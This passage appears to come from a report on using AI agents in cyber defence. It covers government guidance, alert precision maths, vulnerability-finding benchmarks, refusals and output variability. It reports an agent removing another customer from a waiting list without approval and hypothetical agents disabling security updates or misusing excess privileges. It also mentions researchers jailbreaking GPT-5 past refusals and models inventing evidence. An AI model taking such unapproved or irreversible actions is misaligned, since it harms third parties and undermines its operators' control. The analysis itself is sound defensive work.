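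ASD's ACSC and five partner agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK gave broader advice in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026. They told organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them unrestricted access. They also suggested considering whether a repetitive process could be reduced or dropped. Until security practices, tests and standards mature, they advised putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". On this principle, it is better for an agent to quarantine a suspicious file than to delete it, even if deletion saves work.

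The agencies sort the dangers into five categories and illustrate them with invented examples. One category, privilege risk, arises when an agent has more access than it needs. In the agencies' example, a purchasing agent has broad access to an organisation's financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow gains this access and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out the actions.

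Design and configuration risks come from how people set up the system. For example, a customer support agent might check its permissions only when it starts. An attacker who takes over a third-party scheduling component could then use the old permissions to reach account-management functions, and move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

Behaviour risks can arise without an attacker. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require a reboot. This would achieve the stated goal but leave the system easier to attack.

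Structural risks come from connecting many agents and tools. A small flaw causes several agents to keep replanning and passing vague tasks to each other until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false outputs, which others accept as true.

Accountability risks appear after an error. For example, several agents each handle a small part of the decision to approve a payment that turns out to be wrong. The logs are fragmented, and nobody can establish which agent or design choice caused the error.

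ASD's ACSC (2026) described a real incident from August 2026 in which an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's request. The user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, and the agent couldn't reverse it. The agency repeated its advice to restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but the incident also shows how hard it is to recognise such tasks in advance, since few people would think of a waiting list as dangerous. The third question therefore has to cover every action the agent can take, including those that nobody expects it to need.

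### Why defensive work fails a strict test

Taken literally, the May advice would exclude agents from most defensive work, including all five tasks in the table. Even a code search gives the model a company's unpublished source code and produces a list of unfixed flaws, both of which are sensitive. An incident summary draws on private emails and login records. Patching and containment can interrupt an organisation's core services.

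The agencies don't seem to have intended this. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend human approval before an agent resets a system or deletes critical records. For high-stakes actions they suggest requiring several agents to agree and a person to approve. These recommendations would be pointless if agents never went near such actions. (Agents can also agree on a mistake, as three models did with the C function.)

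The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six agencies, left the same tension unresolved in its own summary two weeks later. In the version that New Business republished, the NCSC wrote that agents can be beneficial "including in cyber defence" but that organisations should use them only for low-risk tasks. More usefully, it gave a practical test, under which an agent isn't ready for deployment if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions.

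The term "low-risk" makes more sense when applied to each action that an agent may take without approval. The May guidance supports this reading by recommending that organisations classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An agent could then investigate a break-in serious enough to be high-risk, because without approval it could only look up addresses and collect logs. This reading also fits better with the separate joint guidance *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence*, which supports using AI for analysis, prioritisation and defensive decisions.

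An agent that can only read may still expose sensitive data. It may have access to everyone's email, and nobody can undo a leak. An organisation therefore has to decide what the agent may see as well as what it may change.

### The advantage of a fast response

Asking a person for approval takes time, which defenders may not have during an attack. In its 30 November 2026 alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, CISA reported numerous incidents in which intruders had used agents against US government bodies and critical infrastructure. The agents let attackers work faster and on a larger scale, but the attackers' methods and the flaws they exploited had not changed.

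A rough calculation shows when speed justifies letting an agent act. Take the earlier imaginary trial, in which an agent isolated a machine in two minutes instead of forty and one in fifty of the isolated machines was healthy. Let *p* be the share of isolated machines that really are compromised, *D* the average cost of leaving a compromised machine connected for the extra 38 minutes, and *W* the cost of isolating a healthy one. The agent does better than waiting for an analyst if

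*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *W*.

With *p* at 0.98, the agent is the better choice as long as a wrongful isolation does less than 49 times as much harm as a delay. That may be true for the retailer but not for the hospital. The calculation assumes that the analysts never isolate a healthy machine, which favors them, but also that nobody is trying to fool the agent. If an attacker planted enough false signs to lower *p* to 0.5, the agent would be the better choice only if a wrongful isolation did less harm than a delay.

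Speed is also an argument for automation in general, which needn't involve a language model. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) points out that older malware already spread without human help. WannaCry, the fastest-spreading ransomware in history, spread on its own to an estimated 3 to 16 million computers. It encrypted only a couple of hundred thousand systems because someone activated its kill switch. Defenders also have fast tools, such as SOAR playbooks that can isolate a machine in seconds. A model is useful only when choosing which machine to isolate takes more judgement than a fixed rule can provide.

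CISA's advice in the November alert is compatible with this view. CISA told organisations to designate authorised users who can carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions". It did not tell them to hand containment to agents, though Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, presented the alert as a demand for speed. Much of the delay in an incident comes from finding someone with the authority to disconnect a server and then arguing about what will break. An organisation can have that argument beforehand, whether a person or a program then disconnects the server.

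### Later statements from the NCSC

The NCSC's plans go further than CISA's alert. In mid-2026 the agency set out Cyber Shield, a proposed national defence system in which "red" agents would look for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend against attacks. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that the agents would work across critical infrastructure and that the infrastructure's owners would control them. According to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*, owners could authorise the agents to make "significant real-time changes". This work is hard to describe as low-risk, and the NCSC had signed the May guidance only weeks earlier.

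The contradiction is smaller than it looks because the NCSC was describing a system that did not yet exist. The Record notes that no one had yet achieved fully autonomous repair of vulnerabilities, some of the functions needed significant research and the plan had no timeline. Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input* describes agents identifying flaws and threats first and progressing towards automated repair later. That order fits the five questions, since a report of a flaw is easier to check and less disruptive than an automatic change.

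Staff at security companies were also cautious. In Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*, Michael Adjej of Illumio warned that old equipment and patching schedules would prevent defence from running at true machine speed. Michael Jepson of CybaVerse said that many organisations had more basic problems, such as weak passwords. A fast-responding agent would do little for a company that takes months to turn on two-step login.

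The NCSC's interim advice of 20 August comes closest to resolving the tension. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that organisations should first assess how much autonomy a system needs and what could go wrong. The advice allows higher-risk uses, but with human oversight and stronger technical restrictions. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, describes levels of autonomy ranging from agents that only make suggestions, through agents that need approval for each step, to agents that act alone. The NCSC has said that formal guidance will replace the interim advice.

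In September, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explained in *One does not simply defend agentically* why defenders still couldn't copy attackers. He argued that an attacker's problems are largely technical, such as whether an exploit exists for a particular flaw, while defenders' problems are often political. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026), a consultant's account of Chismon's post, lists examples such as getting a budget approved, finding time to install patches and changing a firewall when nobody knows what might break. An agent may be able to write the firewall rule in a minute, but it can't get the people who depend on the old rule to agree to the change.

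Chismon expected this imbalance to lead to more AI-enabled attacks. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, noted that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. CISA's alert two months later strengthens the case that the danger is real, though it gives no figures for the damage the attackers' agents did.

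Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* that in October NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency listed ten voluntary practices for dealing with rogue agents, from preparation to recovery and reporting. These practices are useful to organisations that have already chosen to run agents, but those organisations still need to choose the agents' tasks carefully.

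An organisation could decide now which machines an agent may isolate, by turning CISA's preapproved actions into a list. Staff would choose which ordinary laptops the agent may disconnect without asking, test how quickly they can reconnect them, and leave out the payroll server and any workstation that displays a pump's pressure or a patient's results. For the excluded machines, the agent would gather the evidence and a person would decide. The same approach wouldn't make it safe to let the agent close alerts, because practising how to reopen them wouldn't help staff work out which one to reopen in a real attack.

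## Measuring how often the model is right

The comparison between a fast agent and a slower analyst depended on the agent's precision, *p*, which is the share of isolated machines that really are compromised. The example assumed that *p* was 98 per cent. An organisation has to measure precision on its own network, because it depends on how common attacks are there as well as on how good the model is.

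### Rare attacks and precision

A test needs past cases with known answers. For alert triage, a SOC can take old alerts that its analysts investigated thoroughly, remove the verdicts and have the model classify them again. The SOC can then calculate the model's recall and its false positive rate, which is the share of harmless alerts that the model flags. This rate is easily confused with the share of flagged alerts that are harmless, which can be very different.

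Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 20 are real attacks. Its model has a recall of 95 per cent, so it flags 19 of the attacks and misses one. It also flags 1 per cent of the 9,980 harmless alerts, or about 100. The analysts therefore receive about 119 alerts, of which 19 are real, so precision is only about 16 per cent.

In general, if *b* is the share of alerts that are real, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

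precision = *r* × *b* / (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

Here *b* is 0.002, so harmless alerts outnumber real ones by 499 to 1, and even a small *f* can produce more false flags than true ones. Perfect recall would raise precision only to about 17 per cent. For precision to reach 50 per cent, the model could flag no more than 19 harmless alerts a day, a false positive rate of 0.19 per cent.

A model with a precision of 16 per cent may still be useful, since the analysts read 119 alerts a day instead of 10,000. The bigger worry is that it misses one attack every day.

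Plain accuracy, the share of all alerts that the model classifies correctly, hides both problems. The model in the example scores 99 per cent, but a program that closed every alert without reading it would score 99.8 per cent.

The rarity of attacks also makes testing difficult. A random sample of 1,000 alerts would contain about two real attacks, far too few to estimate recall. The SOC can instead measure recall on a collection of confirmed attacks, including some staged by penetration testers, and the false positive rate on a random sample of ordinary alerts. It then puts both rates into the formula with its own value of *b*. Calculating precision directly from a mixture of the two collections would be a mistake. On 100 real attacks and 100 harmless alerts, the same model would have a precision of about 99 per cent.

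A small collection of past incidents gives only a rough estimate of the model's recall. If the model catches 19 of 20 confirmed attacks, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 75 to almost 100 per cent. If it catches 190 of 200, the interval is roughly 91 to 97 per cent. Past incidents are also a biased sample, because they include only the attacks that somebody noticed.

The old verdicts need checking too. If an analyst wrongly closed an alert last year, a model that flags it now will appear to be wrong. A second analyst should review the cases where the model and the old verdict disagree, and some where they agree, because both can make the same mistake. The SOC should also keep the final test alerts away from whoever is adjusting the model's instructions, or the instructions will end up tailored to those particular alerts.

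### Code in 2025

Searching code has a similar problem, because most lines contain no flaw. In September 2025 Semgrep, which sells static analysis software, published one of the more careful tests of the time, *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex*. Its researchers had two coding agents look for six kinds of flaw in 11 open-source Python web applications, which together had more than 800,000 lines of code, and reviewed all 445 findings by hand. Claude Code, using Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model, reported 330 flaws, of which 46 were real, a precision of 14 per cent. OpenAI's Codex, using o4-mini, reported 115, of which 21 were real, or 18 per cent.

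Semgrep calls these figures "true positive rates", a term that usually means recall. The recall is unknown because nobody knows how many flaws the applications contain.

Accuracy varied widely around these averages. Claude Code did best on flaws that let one user open another user's records by changing an identifier in a request, where 22 per cent of its reports were real. For SQL injection, where an attacker's text becomes part of a database command, only 2 of its 38 reports were real, although detecting it is routine for static analysis tools. Accuracy varied even more between applications. All 10 of Claude Code's reports of flaws exposing other users' records were real in one application, and none of the 7 were real in another.

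Semgrep's prompt probably made the results worse. It told the agents that someone had reported "several" flaws of the type being tested and asked them to find every one, whether or not the application had any. That instruction might lead a person to report doubtful cases too. The test is still a reason to be cautious about simple prompts and about judging reports by reading them alone. Many findings about users' records looked correct until the researchers tried them.

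Three months later, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2025) published a larger test of seven models in *Large Language Models Cannot Reliably Detect Vulnerabilities in JavaScript*. They collected 1,437 real projects, each in a version with a known flaw and a version with that flaw repaired. A model succeeded if it reported a flaw of the right type in the flawed version. Reporting any flaw in the repaired version counted as a false positive.

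The researchers summarised the results with the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one number:

F1 = 2 × *P* × *R* / (*P* + *R*).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. A tool that reports everything might have a recall of 100 per cent and a precision of 2 per cent, giving it an F1 of about 4 per cent. F1 also gives false alarms and missed problems equal weight, although they are rarely equally important in security. A tool with 90 per cent precision and 30 per cent recall has the same F1 as one with the figures reversed, but a team would use them for different jobs.

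Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a precision of 37.2 per cent, a recall of 34.8 per cent and an F1 of 35.9 per cent. Fei and colleagues then added "noise" to the same projects by inserting function calls that look dangerous but are safe, such as database queries with fixed text that no attacker can influence. Claude's F1 fell to 4.2 per cent, GPT-5's from 32.1 to 17.2 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 36.6 to 20.0 per cent. Misleading comments, such as a claim that the code had passed a security audit, had a smaller effect, lowering Claude's F1 to 27.1 per cent.

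A real project with one flaw repaired may well contain others, and the benchmark would penalise a model for finding one. The published precision and recall imply that Claude reported something in roughly 59 per cent of the repaired projects, and some of those reports could have been right. This penalty is a less likely explanation for the fall from 35.9 to 4.2 per cent, because the underlying projects and the scoring stayed the same. Claude had evidently been relying on how the code looked instead of tracing where its data came from.

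### Confirmed findings in 2026

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tried GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on its code but gave up on using them widely because of false positives. By early 2026 it was getting very different results. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) describes more than 100 bug reports that Anthropic sent Mozilla after using Claude to search Firefox. Mozilla rated 14 of the 22 security flaws as high severity, according to SC Media (2026), and its engineers could check the reports quickly because each came with a small test case. The fixes shipped in Firefox 148 on 24 February.

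Mozilla then built its own harness and later ran Claude Mythos Preview in it. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Mozilla, 2026) reports that the model found 271 of the bugs fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Some were 15 or 20 years old. Firefox releases in April contained 423 security fixes from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

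Mozilla credits better models and a better harness, which has the model write and run a test for each suspected bug and drop those it can't reproduce. The effects of the two are hard to separate. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) notes that the 271 bugs are more than ten times as many as Mozilla found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6, but Mozilla had changed its methods as well as the model. It had already found an "impressive amount" with Opus 4.6 in the new harness.

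The 271 bugs are good evidence that the model finds real flaws, since Mozilla's engineers confirmed and fixed them. But the count isn't enough to calculate the model's precision, because Mozilla doesn't report how many findings its engineers rejected, or its recall, because Mozilla expects to find more bugs. Mozilla assigns a "high" rating based on symptoms such as certain memory errors, so the rating doesn't mean that anyone showed how to attack Firefox with the bug. An attacker would usually need to combine several bugs.

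Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in important software before attackers do, provides a figure for precision, the share of flagged flaws that are real. By 22 May 2026, the model Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 and judged 1,587 (90.6 per cent) to be real.

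Some of the large gap between the Glasswing figure and Semgrep's 14 per cent is surely real improvement, but the two figures measure different things. Semgrep counted everything its agents reported, while the Glasswing figure covers only findings that the model had rated as serious. Anthropic doesn't say whether the firms assessed a random selection or began with the most convincing cases. The software differed too. Many of Mozilla's bugs, for instance, cause a crash or a memory error that a tool can detect automatically, whereas a web page that shows one customer another customer's invoice appears to work perfectly.

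The model was much less reliable about severity. The assessors confirmed a high or critical rating for 1,094 of the 1,752 findings, or 62.4 per cent. If a team had set its priorities by the model's "high" and "critical" labels, more than a third of the findings it treated as urgent would have been less serious or false positives.

A true positive rate depends on what counts as a real finding. On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) defines the rate as the share of reviewed findings that the firms confirmed, including duplicates and flaws that the maintainers decline to fix. This is a reasonable way to measure whether a model understands code, but it counts duplicates as successes even though they waste maintainers' time. In November Anthropic lowered its total of reports sent to maintainers, partly because many were duplicates of its other findings.

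Outsiders were suspicious early on. By 22 May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of 97 patches, according to dashboard figures carried by Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list on open-source security. Bruce Schneier wrote in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that there was something "fishy" about the data, and objected to Anthropic asking for trust without releasing the details. Anthropic says that most reports were still within the usual 90 days for a repair, that it does not learn of every patch, and that maintainers are overloaded and some had asked it to slow down. A missing patch is also poor evidence that a report was false, as PHP's two-year delay showed.

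About five months into the project, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's claims with its public ledger of findings. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. Garrity doubted the true positive rate, by then 91.4 per cent, because the ledger listed 202 findings as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. However, Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when the flaw was already known or when an edit creates a new entry, which weakens the comparison. Garrity's evidence about severity is stronger. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent.

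Garrity also describes the experience of Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Mythos reported five flaws in curl. Three were false positives, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability, so precision was 20 per cent. Five reports are too few to say much about the model. Developers have also examined curl closely for years, and under the formula, precision is lower where few real flaws remain. A company with neglected software may get higher precision from the same model because its code has more real flaws to find.

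None of these projects measured how many flaws the model missed. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) came closer in April by testing five other models on two flaws that Mythos Preview had already found, one in the OpenBSD operating system and one in FreeBSD. Each model had eight attempts at each flaw. When given the whole file and a plain request to find the vulnerability, no model gave a completely correct answer in any of the 80 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw every time. It named the right function for the FreeBSD flaw in seven of its eight attempts, but only after reporting something else.

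The models did much better when Semgrep showed them only the function that contained the flaw. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then identified the FreeBSD flaw and part of its mechanism in all eight attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro still missed the OpenBSD flaw every time, and one DeepSeek answer described that flaw but concluded that the code was safe. Semgrep recommends using fixed rules to choose where a model should look. It has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells such rules, but the results are consistent with it. However, every function in this part of the test contained a flaw, so a model that flagged all code as flawed would have done well. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

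A software team can run a better version of this test on its own code. It runs the model on old versions of its programs, which contain flaws it has since fixed, and counts how many of those flaws the model finds. It then runs the model on the fixed versions to see whether the model still reports the same flaws. The team should choose flaws that it never published, or published only after the model's training ended, because otherwise the model may be repeating its training data.

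### Alerts and incidents

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on SOC work, using exercises from platforms that train junior analysts. The researchers, from Concordia University and Canada's defence research agency, adapted 25 incidents with 229 questions in total. The agent had the evidence files and a command line, and could install more tools. It had to work out, for instance, which address had scanned a network or what a malicious PDF contained.

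Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, correctly answering an average of 81.7 per cent of the questions in each incident. But it answered every question correctly in only 8 of the 25 incidents, and GPT-5 did so in 5. An incident has about nine questions. If each answer had an independent 82 per cent chance of being right, all nine would be right in about 4 of the 25 incidents. Claude did better than that because its mistakes tended to cluster in the harder incidents. For a SOC that needs a full account of a break-in, the number of incidents answered entirely correctly is the more useful measure.

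The researchers recorded three kinds of failure: using up the allowed number of steps, giving up, and confidently giving a wrong answer. Older models often failed in the first two ways. Llama 3.1 8B ran out of steps on 62.9 per cent of the questions, often because it was repeating the same command, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave up on 26.2 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up on only 1.6 per cent and ran out of steps on 5.2 per cent, but gave a wrong answer to 11.5 per cent. GPT-5 failed on 19.3 per cent of the questions, including 14.9 per cent that it answered wrongly.

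The better models fail less often, but a larger share of their failures are wrong answers rather than cases where the model gives up. This is a problem for a SOC because an analyst can see that a model has given up and take over, but a wrong answer is hard to notice when it looks like a right one.

Jajodia and colleagues also identified several causes of error. Models sometimes mistyped a command, misused a tool or investigated too little, for example by flagging the address that sent the most traffic without checking for the pattern of a scan. Some models invented evidence. One error could also spoil later answers, since a model that fails to extract a malicious PDF can't determine what the PDF does. This is a good reason to have a person check the early steps of an investigation before the model continues.

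The exercises were easier than real incidents in one way, because somebody had already written the questions. The researchers removed the most obvious hints, for example by asking whether there was any evidence of a port scan instead of assuming one. But an analyst facing a real break-in has to think of looking for a port scan without being asked. However, these were 2025 models with deliberately simple software around them, and current models would probably score higher.

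In a separate test, four of the models judged 135 network alerts, of which 55 were real attacks and 80 were harmless. GPT-5 classified 98 per cent of the alerts from one source correctly and 97 per cent from the other. Real attacks made up 41 per cent of the test alerts, compared with 0.2 per cent in the imaginary SOC, so these results don't establish that the models are accurate enough to automate triage there. The last column of the table applies each model's error rates to that SOC's 10,000 alerts.

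| Model | Real attacks flagged | Harmless alerts flagged | Precision in the test | Precision with 20 real alerts in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52 of 55 | 0 of 80 | 100% | Unclear |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54 of 55 | 7 of 80 | 89% | About 2% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 51 of 55 | 12 of 80 | 81% | About 1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47 of 55 | 34 of 80 | 58% | About 0.4% |

At the same error rate, Claude's 7 mistakes on 80 harmless alerts would become about 870 false reports a day. GPT-5 made none, but 80 harmless alerts are too few to show that it never would. A model that wrongly flagged 3.7 per cent of harmless alerts would have a 5 per cent chance of classifying all 80 correctly, and it would produce about 370 false reports a day. To show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, a SOC would need to test the model on about 3,000 harmless alerts without a mistake.

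GPT-5 also missed 3 of the 55 real attacks, while Claude missed one. If a SOC only wants a model to put the most urgent alerts at the top of the queue, GPT-5 looks like the better choice. If the model will close alerts that nobody reads again, Claude's extra false reports may be worth accepting to miss fewer attacks, although a difference of two could easily be due to chance.

For threat intelligence, Jajodia and colleagues list three other benchmarks, CTIBench, AthenaBench and CyberSOCEval. Their tasks include scoring the severity of a flaw and matching an attack to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. CyberSOCEval also asks multiple-choice questions about threat reports. Because these questions supply the possible answers, they can't test whether a model would invent an internet address when summarising a report. An intelligence team can check this on its own material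 by having the model list every address and file name in 50 old reports and comparing the lists with the text. Invented items lower precision, and omitted ones lower recall.

### Refusals

An accuracy score normally covers only the questions that a model answers. When Jajodia and colleagues tested GPT-5 on the incidents, some requests produced policy-violation errors, which they bypassed with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety rules. GPT-5's score therefore doesn't reflect those refusals, and few SOCs would want to depend on a jailbreak during an emergency.

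Hugging Face had this problem in July 2026, after an AI agent broke into part of its systems over a weekend. The company wanted models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff began with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The log was full of real attack commands, and the filters couldn't distinguish people investigating an attack from people planning one. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and quotes Hugging Face as saying that they "refused a large part of that work".

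Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so Hugging Face could use its own servers and keep the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in-house. It says the analysis took hours instead of days, but it gives no error rate for the reconstruction. Its business is hosting open models, which is a reason to discount its enthusiasm somewhat. Its advice to choose and test such a model before an incident is still sensible. It adds that it isn't arguing against safety measures on commercial models.

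A SOC can easily overlook refusals in its figures, because they tend to occur on the rare alerts that matter. Suppose the model in the first example refuses to analyse 6 of the 20 real attacks, because they contain malicious commands, and none of the harmless alerts. It has refused only 0.06 per cent of all alerts, but if it flags 95 per cent of the other 14 attacks, it catches about 13 a day instead of 19. The harm is worst if the harness treats a refusal as "nothing found". The SOC should count refusals separately, test for them using commands from real incidents and have the harness send every refused alert to a person.

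Providers can also relax the filters for defenders. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals use its models for legitimate work without some of the usual safeguards. An organisation is better off applying before it needs the exemption and repeating the refusal test once approved, since the other safeguards still apply.

### Losing access to a model

A model can also become unavailable. SuanNi, in *From Claude Fable 5 Shutdown to GLM‑5.2 Full Release*, reports that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and the security-focused Claude Mythos 5 on 10 June 2026, and that users lost access to both within three days, after the US government demanded it. According to an October 2026 Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the withdrawal on 12 June,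 and the models returned on 1 July.

Over those 19 days, the hypothetical SOC would have received about 380 real attacks, and its measurements of the missing model would not have helped with any of them. Routine retirement can also make a model unavailable. Jajodia and colleagues couldn't try Claude 3.5 Sonnet on their newest exercises because Anthropic had retired it in October 2025.

An open-weight model on the organisation's own servers is harder to take away, but any replacement needs the same tests as the original, on the same alerts. For example, the error rates in the table imply that if a SOC had to replace Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-4o-mini, its false reports would rise from about 870 to about 4,200 a day. Its analysts would read nearly five times as many alerts and catch fewer attacks.

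## Why the same input can give different outputs

A large language model often returns different verdicts when it is given the same alerts again. An analyst who submits an alert twice may get "harmless" the first time and "malicious" the second. The causes range from deliberate randomness to rounding errors, and a remedy for one may not fix another. A test that records only one verdict per alert doesn't fairly describe a model whose verdicts vary.

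### Sampling

At each step, a language model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it turns the scores into probabilities and usually draws the next token at random according to them, which is called sampling. A setting called the temperature, *T*, controls how much the draw favours the highest scores. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*),

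where the sum runs over all the tokens. Suppose a model is about to write its verdict on an alert, and only "harmless", "malicious" and "unclear" are plausible, with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | "harmless" | "malicious" | "unclear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

At a temperature of 1, the SOC would see "malicious" about one time in four. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so the software instead takes the highest-scoring token every time. The verdict is then always "harmless", and the SOC no longer sees how close the decision was, although the scores are the same as before.

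The software draws each token at random, using a sequence that starts from a seed, like a fuzzer's, so sampling is repeatable in principle. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) demonstrates this with two copies of a small model run on an ordinary processor with matching seeds. Many current models also write pages of reasoning before the verdict. The software draws each of those tokens too, and the final scores depend on all of them.

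Customers of commercial models increasingly can't control the temperature. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many providers, says in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports the setting. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) tested seven commercial models, each through two services, and requested a temperature of zero. Eight of the fourteen combinations rejected the request. The four combinations using Google models accepted it, but Google's documentation says its models ignore the value. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at zero.

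Suzuki had models judge whether documents about blood glucose meters met a stated requirement, a task that resembles checking evidence against a rule in a security audit. Each of the fourteen combinations of model and service received the same 70 requests five times a day for two days. Within a single day, ten combinations changed their verdict on at least one request. GPT-6 Luna through Microsoft's Azure changed its verdict most often, on 18 requests. The cited evidence changed more often than the verdict. Claude Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's own service changed its verdict on 11 requests but cited different passages on 23. Setting the models' reasoning as low as possible made verdicts less consistent in seven of the eight combinations that allowed it.

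### Rounding and server load

Even at a temperature of zero, the scores themselves can change. Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, if a computer that keeps three digits adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

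In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced the variation in a language model's output to the number of requests that the server was handling. It showed that a popular explanation was largely wrong for these models, namely that the many parts of a graphics processor (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order, which determines the order of addition. When the researchers ran the same large matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU, they got exactly the same result each time.

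A server processes requests from many users together in a batch to use the GPU more efficiently, and the size of the batch can change how the GPU does the arithmetic. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. When only one request is waiting, the GPU divides the work between two processing units. One computes *a* + *b*, the other computes *c* + *d*, and the GPU adds the results. When four requests are waiting, there is enough work to give each unit whole requests, so a single unit adds *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* in sequence. Both methods are valid, but they round differently. The same request can therefore get a different answer when the number of requests from other users changes the batch size.

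Thinking Machines Lab prompted Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, until they named the physicist's birthplace. There, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", and the responses diverged further after that.

At temperature zero, a rounding difference can change the chosen token only when the leading candidates are almost tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much batching shifts token probabilities in four smaller models. The shifts were noticeable for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1, so an answer should rarely change if one token has a probability near 1 at every step. Longer answers have more steps where a near-tie can occur.

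Rounding can also change the output when the seed is fixed. In the table above, at a temperature of 1, the software might pick "harmless" for any random number below 0.665. If the batch shifts that boundary to 0.663, a random number of 0.664 gives "malicious" instead, although the seed and the random number are the same.

### Changes by the provider

Customers see only part of how a commercial service handles their requests. The provider can install a new model version, edit the hidden instructions it places before the customer's text, or route the request to different hardware. For example, a new hidden instruction to take more care with malicious code might lead a model to refuse to analyse an alert that it analysed the day before.

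Such changes can be hard to notice. In Suzuki's test, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict in all five runs on each day, but on one or two requests the verdict changed between the first day and the second, although Google's identifier for the model had not. A customer who tested on only one day would have concluded that the verdicts were stable. Variation also depended on the service. Claude Haiku 4.5's full response varied on 31 of the 70 requests through Anthropic's service and on only 2 through Amazon's. Suzuki tested the services from outside and could not identify the causes, but the results mean that a model's name is not an adequate record of what an organisation tested.

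The organisation's own harness can also make outputs vary. If it attaches the five most similar past tickets to each alert, a new ticket can change the prompt, even though the analyst thinks of the alert as the same input.

### The agent loop

Agents magnify small differences because each result becomes part of the next input, so two runs that begin with different actions go on to work from different material. For example, an agent investigating the accounts laptop that ran a disguised script might look up the unfamiliar address first, learn that a criminal group uses it, and spend the rest of the investigation searching for that group's tools. In another run, the agent might open the script first, notice that it resembles the company's backup software, and start reading about backups.

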